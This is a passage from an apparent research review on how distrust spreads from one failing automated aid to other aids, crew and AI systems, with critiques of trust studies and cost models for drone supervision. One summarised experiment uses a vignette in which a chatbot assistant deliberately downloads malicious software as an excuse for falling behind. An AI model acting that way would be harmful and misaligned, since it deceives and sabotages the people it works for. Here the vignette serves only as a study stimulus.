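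Average trust was lower in the failure group (p = .003), and most of the unrelated devices lost nearly as much trust as the masks did. A test of whether some devices lost more than others just missed significance (p = .066). This pattern is close to the strong form of system-wide trust, in which people give the whole aircraft a single rating. But with about 49 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderately larger loss for the masks. Some online participants may also have given five similar answers out of haste.

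### Oxygen masks and a fuel light

Rice and colleagues gave the oxygen-mask scenario to 94 Americans and a new scenario to another 120. In the new one, a rental car's low-fuel warning comes on when the tank is almost full. Participants rated the warning light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

Trust fell in both studies. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the test, was .37 for the aircraft and .33 for the car. A false fuel light is much less frightening than falling oxygen masks, so a failure doesn't seem to have to be frightening to reduce trust.

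In both studies, some devices lost significantly more trust than others, with a partial eta squared of about .3, compared with .02 in the European study. This rules out the strong form of system-wide trust. But Rice and colleagues did not test the four working devices separately from the failed one, so their main result doesn't show how far the distrust spread.

Their test statistics allow a rough estimate of whether the working devices also lost trust. If only the failed device had lost trust, the statistic for the overall fall would be smaller than the statistic for unequal losses, as long as people who trust one device tend to trust the others. It was larger, at 53.1 against 38.2 for the aircraft and 57.0 against 51.2 for the car, so the working devices must have lost trust too. The statistics also fit a pattern in which participants rated all five devices about equally without a failure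 and rated one differently after a failure.

If the ratings of different devices correlated at between .3 and .7, and the four working devices lost equal amounts of trust, each lost roughly 15% to 40% as much as the failed device. In the weighting formula, that corresponds to a *w* of about 0.5 to 0.8, higher than the 0.45 estimated from Ross's ratings. A higher weight is plausible where the working devices have no track record. A general loss of trust in automation, which the formula doesn't include, could also produce these numbers.

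Both scenarios described false alarms, and Rice and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test misses. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust further than misses did, so a scenario about a miss might produce a smaller effect.

### Which people lose the most trust

Rice and colleagues also looked for characteristics that make people prone to system-wide trust. In the aircraft study they tested 12 predictors: gender, ethnicity, age, income, education, number of flights, miles flown, fear of flying, three questions about experience with automated devices, and how negative participants felt when such devices failed. The car study added two questions about driving.

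Both studies used stepwise regression, a procedure that adds and drops predictors until only the useful ones remain. Only negativity remained in each, and it accounted for 21% of the variation in how much trust people lost in the working devices on the aircraft and 18% in the car.

Stepwise regression often selects predictors that have no real relationship with the outcome. If 12 predictors are unrelated to the outcome and to one another, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold. But chance is unlikely to explain why the same predictor was selected in both studies, with p = .001 for the working devices each time. The null results for the other predictors are less certain because the regressions used only about 49 and 61 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting correlations of about .39 and .35 respectively. Rice and colleagues' claim that the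 effect appears regardless of gender, age or income is therefore too strong.

The bigger problem is that lost trust was measured as the control group's average rating minus the participant's own. That average is the same for everyone, so a lower rating always counts as a greater loss of trust. Someone who already distrusted machines before reading the scenario would appear to have lost a lot of trust. Participants also answered the negativity question after reading the scenario and rating the devices, so the imagined failure may have affected their answers. Checking whether negativity also predicts low ratings in the control group would help to separate lost trust from existing distrust.

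Negativity also isn't specific to the spread of distrust. It predicted lost trust in the failed device almost as well, accounting for 16% and 15% of the variation. It is plausible that people who dislike failing machines trust machines less after a failure, but this finding doesn't identify who generalises from one device to another.

### From machines to crew, and from crew to machines

The same method can test whether distrust spreads from devices to people. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people, half from the United States and half from India. Participants rated the same five devices, as well as the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

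Trust fell in both devices and people, and the drop extended beyond the masks. When Mehta and Rice repeated the analysis without the masks, which Rice and colleagues had not done, the failure still had a clear effect (partial eta squared .18, compared with .21 with the masks included).

*Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2019) tested the reverse effect, from a person's error to trust in automation. Its 400 participants, again from the two countries, imagined a flight on which the aircraft unexpectedly started to descend and the pilot admitted an error. Even with the pilot left out of the analysis, trust in the other people and in the five devices fell (partial eta squared .19).

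The two studies can be compared by the correlation between reading about the failure and trust in the devices or people that did not fail. A more negative correlation means a greater loss of trust.

| What failed | Participants | Trust in devices | Trust in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | United States | −.52 | −.44 |
| Oxygen masks | India | −.35 | −.32 |
| Pilot | United States | −.48 | −.55 |
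| Pilot | India | −.26 | −.36 |

Across all four rows, a machine's failure reduced trust in machines somewhat more than trust in people, and a person's error did the reverse. The differences are small, but a test in each study confirmed that devices and people lost different amounts of trust. People apparently distinguish machines from crew, but this only slightly limits the spread of distrust.

Calling the other devices and people "unrelated" is questionable in both scenarios. The maintenance manager may well be responsible for faulty masks, and an unexpected descent involves the autopilot and the flaps. Some participants may have doubted the pilot's explanation and suspected the equipment. Mehta and colleagues conclude from the fall in trust in automation that passengers are not ready for more automated aircraft, but one imagined descent is weak evidence for that. Their observation that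 a pilot's mistake did not make automation look better by comparison is better supported. By contrast, Ross's participants, who judged real advice, rated a good human adviser higher beside a poor one.

Participants in both studies also rated how they felt about the flight. In six of the eight combinations in the table, the failure had no significant link with trust once the analysis controlled for these feelings. This suggests that bad feelings lower trust in everything on board. But the studies randomly assigned only the failure, so lower trust may instead have caused the bad feelings, since someone who has decided that the aircraft is unsafe will also report feeling bad about the flight. A third group that imagined severe turbulence, which is frightening but nobody's fault, would show how much of the loss of trust comes from fear alone.

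Americans reacted more strongly than Indians in both studies. In the oxygen-mask study, the failure lowered Americans' average feelings rating from 1.16 to −1.30 and Indians' from 1.03 to −0.51. Mehta and Rice attribute the difference to culture, since people in individualist societies may learn to question more and trust less. But the Americans also gave higher trust ratings than the Indians when nothing went wrong. If Americans tended to use the ends of the scale more, that would produce both results even if distrust spread equally far in both groups.

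### One human adviser and one automated one

Participants in scenario studies have no record of the crew's performance, but those in a 2023 experiment could compare a human adviser with an automated one over many decisions. Fifty people, mostly students, searched sonar images for underwater mines with advice from an automated recognition system and a "co-commander" in the next room. The co-commander's advice actually came from the same computer program, which let the researchers fix its accuracy at 73%.

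The automated system made errors on about 31% of images in both groups. In one group it gave false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 5.6%, and in the other these rates were reversed. Participants judged 340 images in three blocks, without feedback on their accuracy, and filled in trust questionnaires before the first block and after each one.

Trust in the automated system fell over the session by about the same amount in both groups, while trust in the co-commander stayed steady. The machine's errors did not obviously reduce trust in the co-commander, although the scenario studies might suggest they would. However, the experiment had no group with an accurate machine, so trust in the co-commander might have risen without those errors.

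The machine's type of error did seem to affect trust in the co-commander. Participants whose machine mostly missed mines trusted the co-commander more than those whose machine mostly gave false alarms (p = .049), although the co-commander performed equally well in both groups. The co-commander may have looked better by contrast when pointing out mines that the machine had missed. Alternatively, the false alarms may have lowered trust in the co-commander, which would match the eight-gauge result.

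The evidence for either explanation is weak. The p-value is just below the significance threshold, and the comparison averages over all four questionnaires, including the one participants filled in before seeing any errors. If the machine's errors caused the difference, the gap between the groups should have grown over the session, but the test for this was not significant (p = .14).

### From one AI system to others

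People also hear about AI failures in the news and may draw conclusions about systems they have never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this, with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, participants read that an algorithm, or a person, employed by one US state had miscalculated disability benefits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, in another state was to miscalculate.

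Participants expected the second algorithm to fail more than the second person. In the first study, the averages were 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in computing and high technology (5.30 and 4.78). In another study, the gap did not vary detectably with participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. Rice and colleagues likewise found no effect of participants' knowledge of automated devices.

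Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as more alike than human workers. Participants rated the similarity of the algorithms doing such work across the country at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the people doing it. To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common. The rating for the second algorithm dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person.

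The instruction was heavy-handed, since participants were told outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together. But it worked, whereas giving drones different colours and wing shapes had not. A plausible reason is that it gave participants information about how the systems were made, which, unlike colour, bears on whether they share faults.

Adding human oversight also closed the gap. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, the rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. But the oversight changed what participants were rating. They may have expected the algorithm to make as many mistakes as one deciding alone and the person to catch them, in which case distrust still spread to the second algorithm as before.

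In these comparisons, people expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person. None included participants who read about no failure, so some of that difference may have existed before anyone read the article. Several studies partly addressed this by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but that figure covers all calculations and doesn't separate algorithms' mistakes from people's. The effect of the contractor information is easier to interpret because both groups read about the same failed algorithm.

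A study by Longoni and colleagues, which resembles Rice and colleagues' work on negativity, also lacked a no-failure group. The researchers measured 400 participants' discomfort with new technology before they read the article, which avoids the problem of asking afterwards. The more uncomfortable participants were, the more their expectations of the algorithm and the person differed. Without that group, this could mean either that the more uncomfortable participants generalised more from the failure or that they always expected algorithms to be worse.

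When researchers asked about consequences, participants who had read about a failed algorithm were less inclined to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate. Among 201 parents and expectant parents asked about family assistance, the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. These were stated intentions, not applications, but unlike most ratings they concern a choice people actually face.

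*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) does include a no-failure comparison, though for moral judgements. In its first experiment, about 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant in an office. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do so.

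The misdeed raised the chatbot's rating from 2.63 to 4.53 and the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, so the group's rating rose 63% as much as the individual's. For human assistants the figure was 31%, partly because participants judged the individual human much more harshly. The group rating rose by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for humans, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07).

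In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. One AI's misdeed still affected judgements of all AIs, but one human's misdeed no longer affected judgements of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest, much as Longoni and colleagues do, that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. Participants also had a lifetime of evidence about humans and far less about AIs, so one assistant's behaviour would change their view of humans less.

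People who judge chatbots more likely to behave immorally may still trust their work. Someone could suspect a chatbot of sabotage and still accept its arithmetic, or check the sums of one they consider harmless. The experiments did not ask participants to rely on a second AI system, so they can't show whether one chatbot's misdeed would make people check the work of other systems.

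## Why distrust spreads, and when it should

After reading that one state's benefits algorithm had failed, people expected fewer errors from another state's algorithm if they knew that different contractors had trained the two. They seem to have considered whether the algorithms shared a fault. Other results, such as the loss of trust in flight attendants after an oxygen-mask failure, look less like reasoning.

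Distrust could spread for four reasons, and more than one may apply at once. People may infer that the aids share a fault, forget under a heavy workload which aid erred, feel bad about everything after a failure, or treat similar aids as one category. Only the inference of a shared fault gives people a good reason to trust a reliable aid less.

### Inferring a shared fault

Suppose two drones, A and B, run the same software, and the operator doesn't know how good it is. With probability 0.9 it is a good version that is correct 95% of the time, and with probability 0.1 it is a bad version that is correct 70% of the time. Before the flight, each drone's expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925.

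Drone A then gets 3 of its first 10 calls wrong. That happens about 1% of the time with good software and 27% of the time with bad software. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, combines these chances with the starting probabilities:

P(bad software) = (0.1 × 0.267) / (0.1 × 0.267 + 0.9 × 0.0105) ≈ 0.74

Drone B has not yet made a call, but its expected accuracy has already fallen to 0.26 × 0.95 + 0.74 × 0.70, or about 0.77. If B then makes 10 correct calls, the probability of bad software drops to about 0.12, and B's expected accuracy returns to about 0.92.

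If the drones run separate software, and each version is good or bad independently of the other, A's errors are no evidence about B. The table compares the two cases.

| Expected accuracy | Same software: A | Same software: B | Separate software: A | Separate software: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| After A errs on 3 of 10 calls | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.925 |
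| After B makes 10 correct calls | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

If drones A and B run the same software, they have the same expected accuracy at every stage, because the software alone determines it. An operator would then be right to hold one trust value for both, which is the strong form of system-wide trust. If the drones run separate software, component-specific trust would be right.

Operators often don't know whether the drones share software. An operator who thinks there is a 50% chance that they do should put B's accuracy at about 0.85 after A's errors, halfway between the estimates for the two cases. If B then makes 10 correct calls, the difference between the drones' records is evidence against shared software, and the probability that they share it falls to about 25%. For such an operator, pull-down should be partial and should fade as the good drone builds up a record.

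The example also shows that giving more weight to failures than to successes can be reasonable. One error multiplies the odds that the software is bad by six (0.30 / 0.05), and it takes about six correct calls to cancel that out. Someone who reasoned carefully about an aid that is usually good would therefore lose more trust after a failure than they gained after a success, a pattern Yang and colleagues describe as a negativity bias.

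If distrust spreads because people infer that the aids share a fault, it should spread less when they learn that the aids' errors have separate causes, and it should fade as the good aid keeps succeeding. The information about contractors had the expected effect, and in Muir and Moray's study, operators' distrust did not spread beyond the faulty component.

Other results count against inference as a full explanation. If it were, distrust would spread most between robots of the same type, as Ross expected, but robots of a different type lost at least as much trust. Inference also can't explain why, with eight gauges, one aid's false alarms made people doubt the other aids when they gave no alarm.

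People also differ in how they update their trust. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) asked 130 people to look for threats in drone photographs with the help of an automated detector, which was right on 62% to 70% of 100 trials. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and the ratings fell into three patterns. Some people updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, "oscillators" swung widely in their trust, and "disbelievers" trusted the detector very little throughout. With only one detector, the experiment can't show whether distrust spreads, but its results make it unlikely that a single account of inference fits everyone. For example, an average weight of 0.45 in the weighting formula could come from 45% of people giving all the aids one value and 55% judging each aid separately.

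### Forgetting which aid erred

An operator busy with other work may remember that a drone reported a rock as a vehicle but not which drone it was. Suppose four drones make 100 calls each, and the northern drone makes 30 errors while the others make none. If the operator blames 30% of those errors on the other three drones, in equal shares, the northern drone will seem to have made 21 errors and each of the others 3, for apparent accuracies of 79% and 97%.

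The weighting formula gives the same figures with *w* = 0.4. Someone who forgets where errors came from and someone who deliberately averages the aids' records can therefore give identical ratings. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking them which aid made each error.

If distrust spreads because people forget which aid made the errors, it should spread further when people are busy or have many similar aids to watch, and a display of each aid's past errors should prevent it. Shaw's uninformed students rated their four drones about the same, which fits this explanation, but they may never have known which drone was faulty.

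The evidence on workload is weaker, because the system-wide pattern also appeared when people had little else to do. Forgetting can't explain the results from the written scenarios either, because participants knew exactly which device had failed and still trusted the others less.

### A bad feeling about everything nearby

A failure can frighten or annoy people, and a bad mood may make them trust everything around them less. If so, distrust should spread even to devices and people with no connection to the fault. An unpleasant event that no aid caused should have the same effect, and information about the aids' software should make little difference.

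The scenario studies fit part of this prediction, since distrust spread to both crew and unrelated devices, and people with more negative feelings about failing machines reported lower trust. Yang and colleagues' results also fit part of it. When the aid's recommendation was wrong, participants lost more trust if their own final answer was wrong too. Someone judging only the aid's accuracy would have lost the same amount of trust either way. Participants may have been reacting to the bad result, or they may have blamed the aid for misleading them.

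A bad feeling doesn't explain gains in trust, however. In the smart-home study, students with one assistant trusted the good rooms more after the living room began to fail, and Ross's participants trusted a poor human adviser more when they also had a good one. Bad feelings may still add to the loss of trust in some settings, particularly frightening ones.

### Treating the aids as one category

People may form an opinion of "search drones" or "algorithms" and apply it to every member of the group. This often leads to the same judgement as inferring a shared cause, because aids of the same kind often have the same faults. But people who judge by category would keep generalising even when they know that similar aids fail for separate reasons, whereas people who infer causes would stop.

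Longoni and colleagues' participants saw algorithms as more similar to one another than human workers are, which fits the category explanation. But the contractor information changed both how similar the algorithms seemed and how likely they were to share faults, so it can't separate the two explanations. The experiment with drones of different colours and wing shapes can't separate them either, because all the drones still did the same job.

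The category explanation fits Ross's robot results better than the inference explanation does, because the similar and dissimilar robots did the same job. It fits the oxygen-mask scenarios less well, unless "everything on this aircraft" counts as a category. The explanation is hard to refute if researchers can choose the category after seeing the results, so they would need to measure beforehand how people group the aids.

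### Models of how trust transfers

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) mathematically modeled a similar kind of transfer, in which trust moves between tasks done by the same machine. The 32 participants watched either a household robot or a simulated self-driving car succeed at two tasks or fail at both. The household robot's tasks were picking up objects and moving around a room. Before and after the demonstrations, participants rated how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

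Trust changed most for tasks in the same category as those participants had watched, but it also changed for less similar tasks. In the household setting, ratings of a task in the same category differed from ratings of the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for a task in the other category. If a robot dropped a bottle, people would therefore lose a lot of trust in its ability to pick up a can and a little in its ability to cross the room. The weighting formula describes a similar partial transfer between aids, but here the amount depends on similarity.

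Soh and colleagues represent each task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and trust as a function that has a value at every point. Their Bayesian model measures the similarity of two tasks at distance *d* as

similarity = exp(−*d*²).

In the simplest version of the model, a failure on one task lowers the underlying trust score for an untried task in proportion to how similar the two tasks are. If the score for the failed task falls by 1 point, the score for a task at distance 0.5 falls by 0.78 points, and the score for a task at distance 2 falls by only 0.02. Once the robot has tried the second task, its record on that task also counts, so the original failure has less effect.

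The researchers also trained a neural network to learn the updates from data, and a hybrid that adds a learned correction to the Bayesian update. They compared these models with one that has a single trust value for all tasks, testing how well each predicted the ratings of people whose data they had not used in training. In the household setting, the hybrid's predictions were off by 0.158 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single-value model's by 0.182. The improvement is modest, and each figure has a standard error of 0.011. The correction helped, which suggests that people's updates were not purely Bayesian.

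The model's predictions can be no better than its measure of similarity. Soh and colleagues placed tasks in the space according to the words that describe them. After the robot had successfully moved around obstacles, the hybrid model gave it a trust value of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". A measure based on drones' colours or names could be similarly misleading if the drones ran different software.

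Replacing the tasks with drones would turn this into a model of system-wide trust. Two drones would be close together if the operator thought they shared software, and far apart if not. Soh and colleagues did not test this, and they list transfer to a new but similar robot as an open question. The model would also have to represent how the operator's beliefs about shared software change, as in the Bayesian example, because with a fixed distance B's good record could not lead the operator to think that the drones differ.

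Trust in a drone can also come from other people. *Enabling Team of Teams*, a conference paper by Guo, Yang and Shi first circulated as *TIP* (2023), models trust in teams of several people and several robots. In the model, a person's trust in each drone depends on a running total of positive evidence, which grows with each success, and one of negative evidence, which grows with each failure. A teammate's report of higher trust than the person's own also adds to the positive total, and a report of lower trust adds to the negative one. These reports count more if the person trusts the teammate. Fifteen pairs of participants did a search task with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%, and the model predicted their trust ratings better than a baseline model did.

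Guo and colleagues assume that a person's direct experience with one drone doesn't affect their trust in the other, since their model has no term for such an effect. A model with that term might have fitted better, so their model's good fit doesn't show that distrust stayed with the faulty drone. Distrust could still spread between drones in their model through teammates' reports. If a teammate wrongly lowers their trust in a good drone because the other one failed, and reports this, the listener will trust the good drone less without having seen either drone make an error.

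### Shared faults in current fleets

In a real fleet, an operator who infers a shared fault will often be right. Drones of the same model usually run identical software, so they share its weaknesses. Software from different makers may also share faults if the makers trained it on the same images. Fog or low sun can mislead every camera in an area, whatever software it uses. Jamming, the deliberate blocking of radio signals, can cut the data links or satellite navigation of every drone within range.

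Recent measurements show how much different programs' errors overlap. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on 2,000 driving-simulator images and calculated how often at least one detector in each of the 21 possible pairs was right. Both detectors were wrong on about 15% of detections for pairs from the YOLO family, which have similar designs, and on about 7% for the best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different designs.

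Based on their published figures, the detectors in these pairs would both have been wrong in about 4% of cases if their errors were independent. Two YOLO detectors were both wrong almost four times as often as that, and the best pair nearly twice as often. Pairing different designs did not always help. SSD and one of the YOLO detectors were both wrong in 16% of cases, more than any other pair.

Nagao and Machida also gave one detector the images from up to five cameras mounted side by side on the car. With five cameras, about 10% of detections were wrong in every view. When five different detectors used one camera, all five were wrong on 4%. So identical copies repeated many of their errors even with slightly different views. However, the cameras were at most 60 centimetres from the central one, and the study used a single simulated town.

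Some images cause errors in almost any program. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten models that classify the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. Of the pixels that at least one model got wrong, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. The errors seem to come partly from the scene, since certain materials reflect light in similar ways.

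Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. Buying aids from several makers would therefore reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs, and recommends measuring diversity instead of assuming it.

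These studies measure errors on the same input, while drones over separate sectors see different places. If two drones mistake the same rock for a vehicle, neither is much use for checking the other. If they search different ground, the operator needs to know whether they have the same weakness. When the northern drone mistakes rocks and shadows for vehicles, that is evidence about an identical drone over rocky ground, but much weaker evidence about one over a lake. Fog, by contrast, affects different kinds of drones in the same valley but not identical drones elsewhere.

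### When lower trust in a good aid is a mistake

In the experiments, the researchers set each aid's reliability separately, so one aid's errors did not predict another's. Participants don't seem to have had a way to know this. The researchers told some of them how reliable each aid was, but don't seem to have told anyone in the gauge or drone experiments that the aids failed independently. Guo and colleagues told participants that the practice drone would not be in the test, which discouraged them from carrying over their trust but left open whether the two test drones shared faults.

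The pull-down in these experiments is therefore not necessarily an error in reasoning. Someone who sees one of four similar gauge aids fail, and has seen few judgements from the others, has a fair reason to suspect a common fault. Their trust in the good aids may be lower than those aids' reliability warrants and still be reasonable given what they know.

This defence doesn't cover every case. Shaw's informed students trusted three perfect drones less because a fourth was faulty, even though they received feedback. If they believed the stated accuracy and expected it to last, their lower ratings were a mistake, because the fourth drone's fault gave them no reason to doubt the others, even if all four ran the same software.

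Distrust should spread from a faulty aid to a good one when a common cause is plausible, the good aid's own record is too short to rule it out, and the operator's doubt concerns something the fault could affect. For example, an operator is right to trust every drone in a foggy valley less until the fog clears. Distrust should not spread when the operator knows that the aids fail independently, when a long record shows that the good aid works, or when the doubt concerns something the fault doesn't affect. An operator who has watched one drone misread shadows at dusk has no good reason to doubt an identical drone at noon.

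A drone's successes can restore trust only if the operator learns of them. In the Bayesian example, the operator knows that B's 10 calls were correct. If no one checks the calls, B's expected accuracy stays at 0.77, and the operator's distrust is reasonable but may last all day.

Failing to spread distrust can also be a mistake. An operator who knows that A and B run the same software but still trusts B at 0.925 after A's three errors overrates B by about 16 percentage points on the available evidence. A designer who tried to eliminate system-wide trust would encourage this mistake in a fleet of identical drones.

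### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could separate the four explanations by changing what people believe about the aids while keeping the aids' errors fixed. Participants would supervise either three perfect drones and one that is 70% reliable, or four perfect drones as a control. The researchers would vary three other features independently. They would tell participants that the drones run either the same software or separately developed and tested software, give the drones either the same job or different jobs, and either display each drone's past errors beside its video feed or not.

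Another group would supervise four perfect drones and lose points because of something no drone caused, such as a scoring fault. This would test whether a bad feeling alone lowers trust. The table gives the main result that each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies.

| Change | Shared fault | Forgetting | Bad feeling | One category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learn that the software is separate | Pull-down disappears | No change | No change | No change |
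| The drones have different jobs but the same software | Pull-down remains | Pull-down may shrink, because the drones are easier to tell apart | No change | Pull-down disappears |
| A display lists each drone's errors | Pull-down fades faster | Pull-down disappears | No change | No change |
| Participants lose points through no drone's fault | No effect | No effect | Trust in every drone falls | No effect |

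The researchers should count how often participants check the three perfect drones and collect separate trust ratings throughout the session. At the end, they should ask which drone made the errors and whether participants believed what they were told about the software. Participants told that the drones run separate software may still lose trust in the perfect ones. Without the last question, the researchers couldn't tell whether those participants judged the drones by category or didn't believe the instruction.

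The experiment would have to be large, because its aim is to detect changes in pull-down, not just pull-down itself. Suppose pull-down is 0.37 standard deviations, the size Ross found for similar robots, and separate software removes it completely. Detecting that change with 80% probability would take a total of about 920 people across the 16 main groups, plus the group that loses points. If separate software removed only half of the pull-down, the main groups would need about four times as many people.

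## Supervising a fleet whose sensors differ in reliability

Whatever makes distrust spread, an operator with a mixed fleet has to decide whether to accept each call a drone makes or check the video. Pull-down harms performance only when it changes that decision, so the harm depends on how accurate the drones and the operator are and how long a check takes.

### What it costs to treat all drones alike

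Suppose four drones photograph sites and call each one "vehicle" or "no vehicle". Three are correct on 95% of calls and the fourth on 70%. The operator, judging from the video alone, is correct on 82%. Accepting a call takes 2 seconds and checking it takes 10. The table compares three ways of handling four calls, one from each drone.

| What the operator does | Correct | Time for four calls |
|---|---|---|
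| Accepts the three good drones' calls and checks the fourth's | 91.8% | 16 seconds |
| Accepts every call | 88.8% | 8 seconds |
| Rejects all four drones' calls and checks every video | 82% | 40 seconds |

The figure in the first row is (95 + 95 + 95 + 82) / 4. Compared with checking only the fourth drone, accepting everything loses 3 percentage points and saves 8 seconds, while checking everything loses nearly 10 points and takes two and a half times as long. An operator who checks everything can handle only 6 calls a minute, so a queue builds up if 10 arrive each minute. An operator who checks only the fourth drone can handle 15.

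A fall in trust does no harm if the operator's decisions stay the same. Suppose the operator accepts a drone's calls whenever they believe the drone is more accurate than their own eyes. Their estimate of a good drone's accuracy can then drop from 95% to 83% without changing any decisions. With the weight of 0.45 that best fitted Ross's ratings, a good drone would seem about 92% reliable and the faulty one about 78%, so the operator would still accept the good drones' calls and check the faulty one's.

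Averaging never makes this operator reject the good drones, because each drone seems 88.75% reliable even at *w* = 1. Averaging does harm once *w* passes 0.64, when the faulty drone seems more accurate than the operator. The operator then accepts its calls and is correct on 88.75% overall. This operator would check everything only under a harsher rule, such as judging every drone by the worst one.

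Most people don't change their behaviour all at once, however. For every 10% of the good drones' calls that the operator checks instead of accepting, accuracy falls by about 1 percentage point and every four calls take 2.4 seconds longer. An operator who checks more than about 31% of them is correct less often than one who accepts every call, and takes almost three times as long.

Even the faulty drone isn't always worth checking. A check adds 8 seconds and raises the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 67 seconds of the operator's time (8 / 0.12). An error surely matters that much in a search for a missing person, but it may not in a count of parked cars.

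These figures assume that the operator knows each drone's reliability and that the drones err independently, so the fourth drone's mistakes don't indicate that the others have become less reliable. They also assume that false alarms and misses are equally harmful, that the operator is equally accurate in every sector, and that the operator's own judgment replaces the drone's call whenever the operator checks it.

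The last two assumptions could easily fail. If the rocks and shadows that mislead the northern drone also mislead the operator and lower the operator's accuracy there to 70%, checking that drone gains nothing. An operator who looks at a good drone's video but overrules the drone only when certain will lose time but hardly any accuracy.

Jackson concluded that an unreliable drone may also harm operators' performance. Some of that harm would occur even if operators' trust in the other drones did not fall, because a 60% reliable drone gives the operator more wrong calls to handle.

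### When an aid is worse than none

Research on single aids suggests that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%, a figure usually taken from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold at around 75% and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

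A poor aid is worse than none when the operator relies on it. If the operator accepts 40% of the fourth drone's calls and checks the rest, accuracy across all of that drone's calls is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 82 = 77%, compared with 82% for an operator who has no aid in that sector. An operator who never accepts the drone's calls stays at 82%.

The 70 to 75% figure is a poor guide to any particular fleet. In the invented fleet, the operator is 82% accurate unaided, so a drone has to be more than 82% reliable to improve accuracy. If the operator were only 65% accurate, perhaps because the video was poor, the 70% drone would help. A time limit would also favour the drone, since a quick answer that is right 70% of the time is better than no answer.

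A reliability percentage also doesn't show how well an aid can detect events. Wickens and Colcombe equate 75% reliability with a sensitivity score of 1.35, but the two match only when false alarms and misses are about equally common and about half of all cases contain the event. If one place in ten holds a vehicle, a drone that never reports anything is correct 90% of the time but detects no vehicles.

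Wickens and Colcombe's experiments show how much the type of error can matter. Student pilots steered a cursor while watching for aircraft on a collision course, with help from an alert that was right for 60 of 80 aircraft, or 75%. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and in the other 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. A designer who looked only at reliability would have expected the same results from both alerts.

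The steering result differs from that of Dixon and colleagues, whose false-alarm-prone aid made students track worse, perhaps because it sounded on nearly every trial. Also, Wickens and Colcombe compared two separate experiments instead of randomly assigning pilots to the two alerts.

### Stating each drone's reliability

The simplest remedy for pull-down is to tell the operator how reliable each drone is. Walliser and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of this remedy, in a study of how common system-wide trust is and how to reduce it. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the study and reproduces some of its results.

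The paper's first study is almost certainly the four-drone experiment that Shaw and the 2016 paper describe, since it has the same four groups and its statistics imply the same 161 students. It therefore adds no new participants, but it reports separately how often students checked each drone, which is needed to test for pull-down.

Information helped most when all four drones were perfect. In that condition, students who received information checked far fewer photographs than those who didn't. When one drone was 70% reliable, informed students checked the three perfect drones less often than the faulty one, but more often than informed students whose drones were all perfect.

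Walliser and colleagues take this as evidence of pull-down, but the statistical test they report is less specific. It compares the pattern of checking across all four drones between the two informed groups, and a jump in checks on the faulty drone alone would be enough to make the result significant. The average checking rates for the three perfect drones did differ in the predicted direction, but directly comparing the rates for those drones between the groups, which had about 40 students each, would provide stronger evidence.

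The extra checks had little effect on accuracy. Students with a faulty drone were less accurate only on that drone's calls, so pull-down in this experiment mainly wasted time. The same checks would have caused errors for an operator whose own judgement was only 82% accurate.

Among students without information, a faulty drone did not detectably pull down trust in the others, but only because these students distrusted every drone, even when all four were perfect. A designer who judged the displays by pull-down alone would prefer the version with no information, although it left students' trust less well calibrated.

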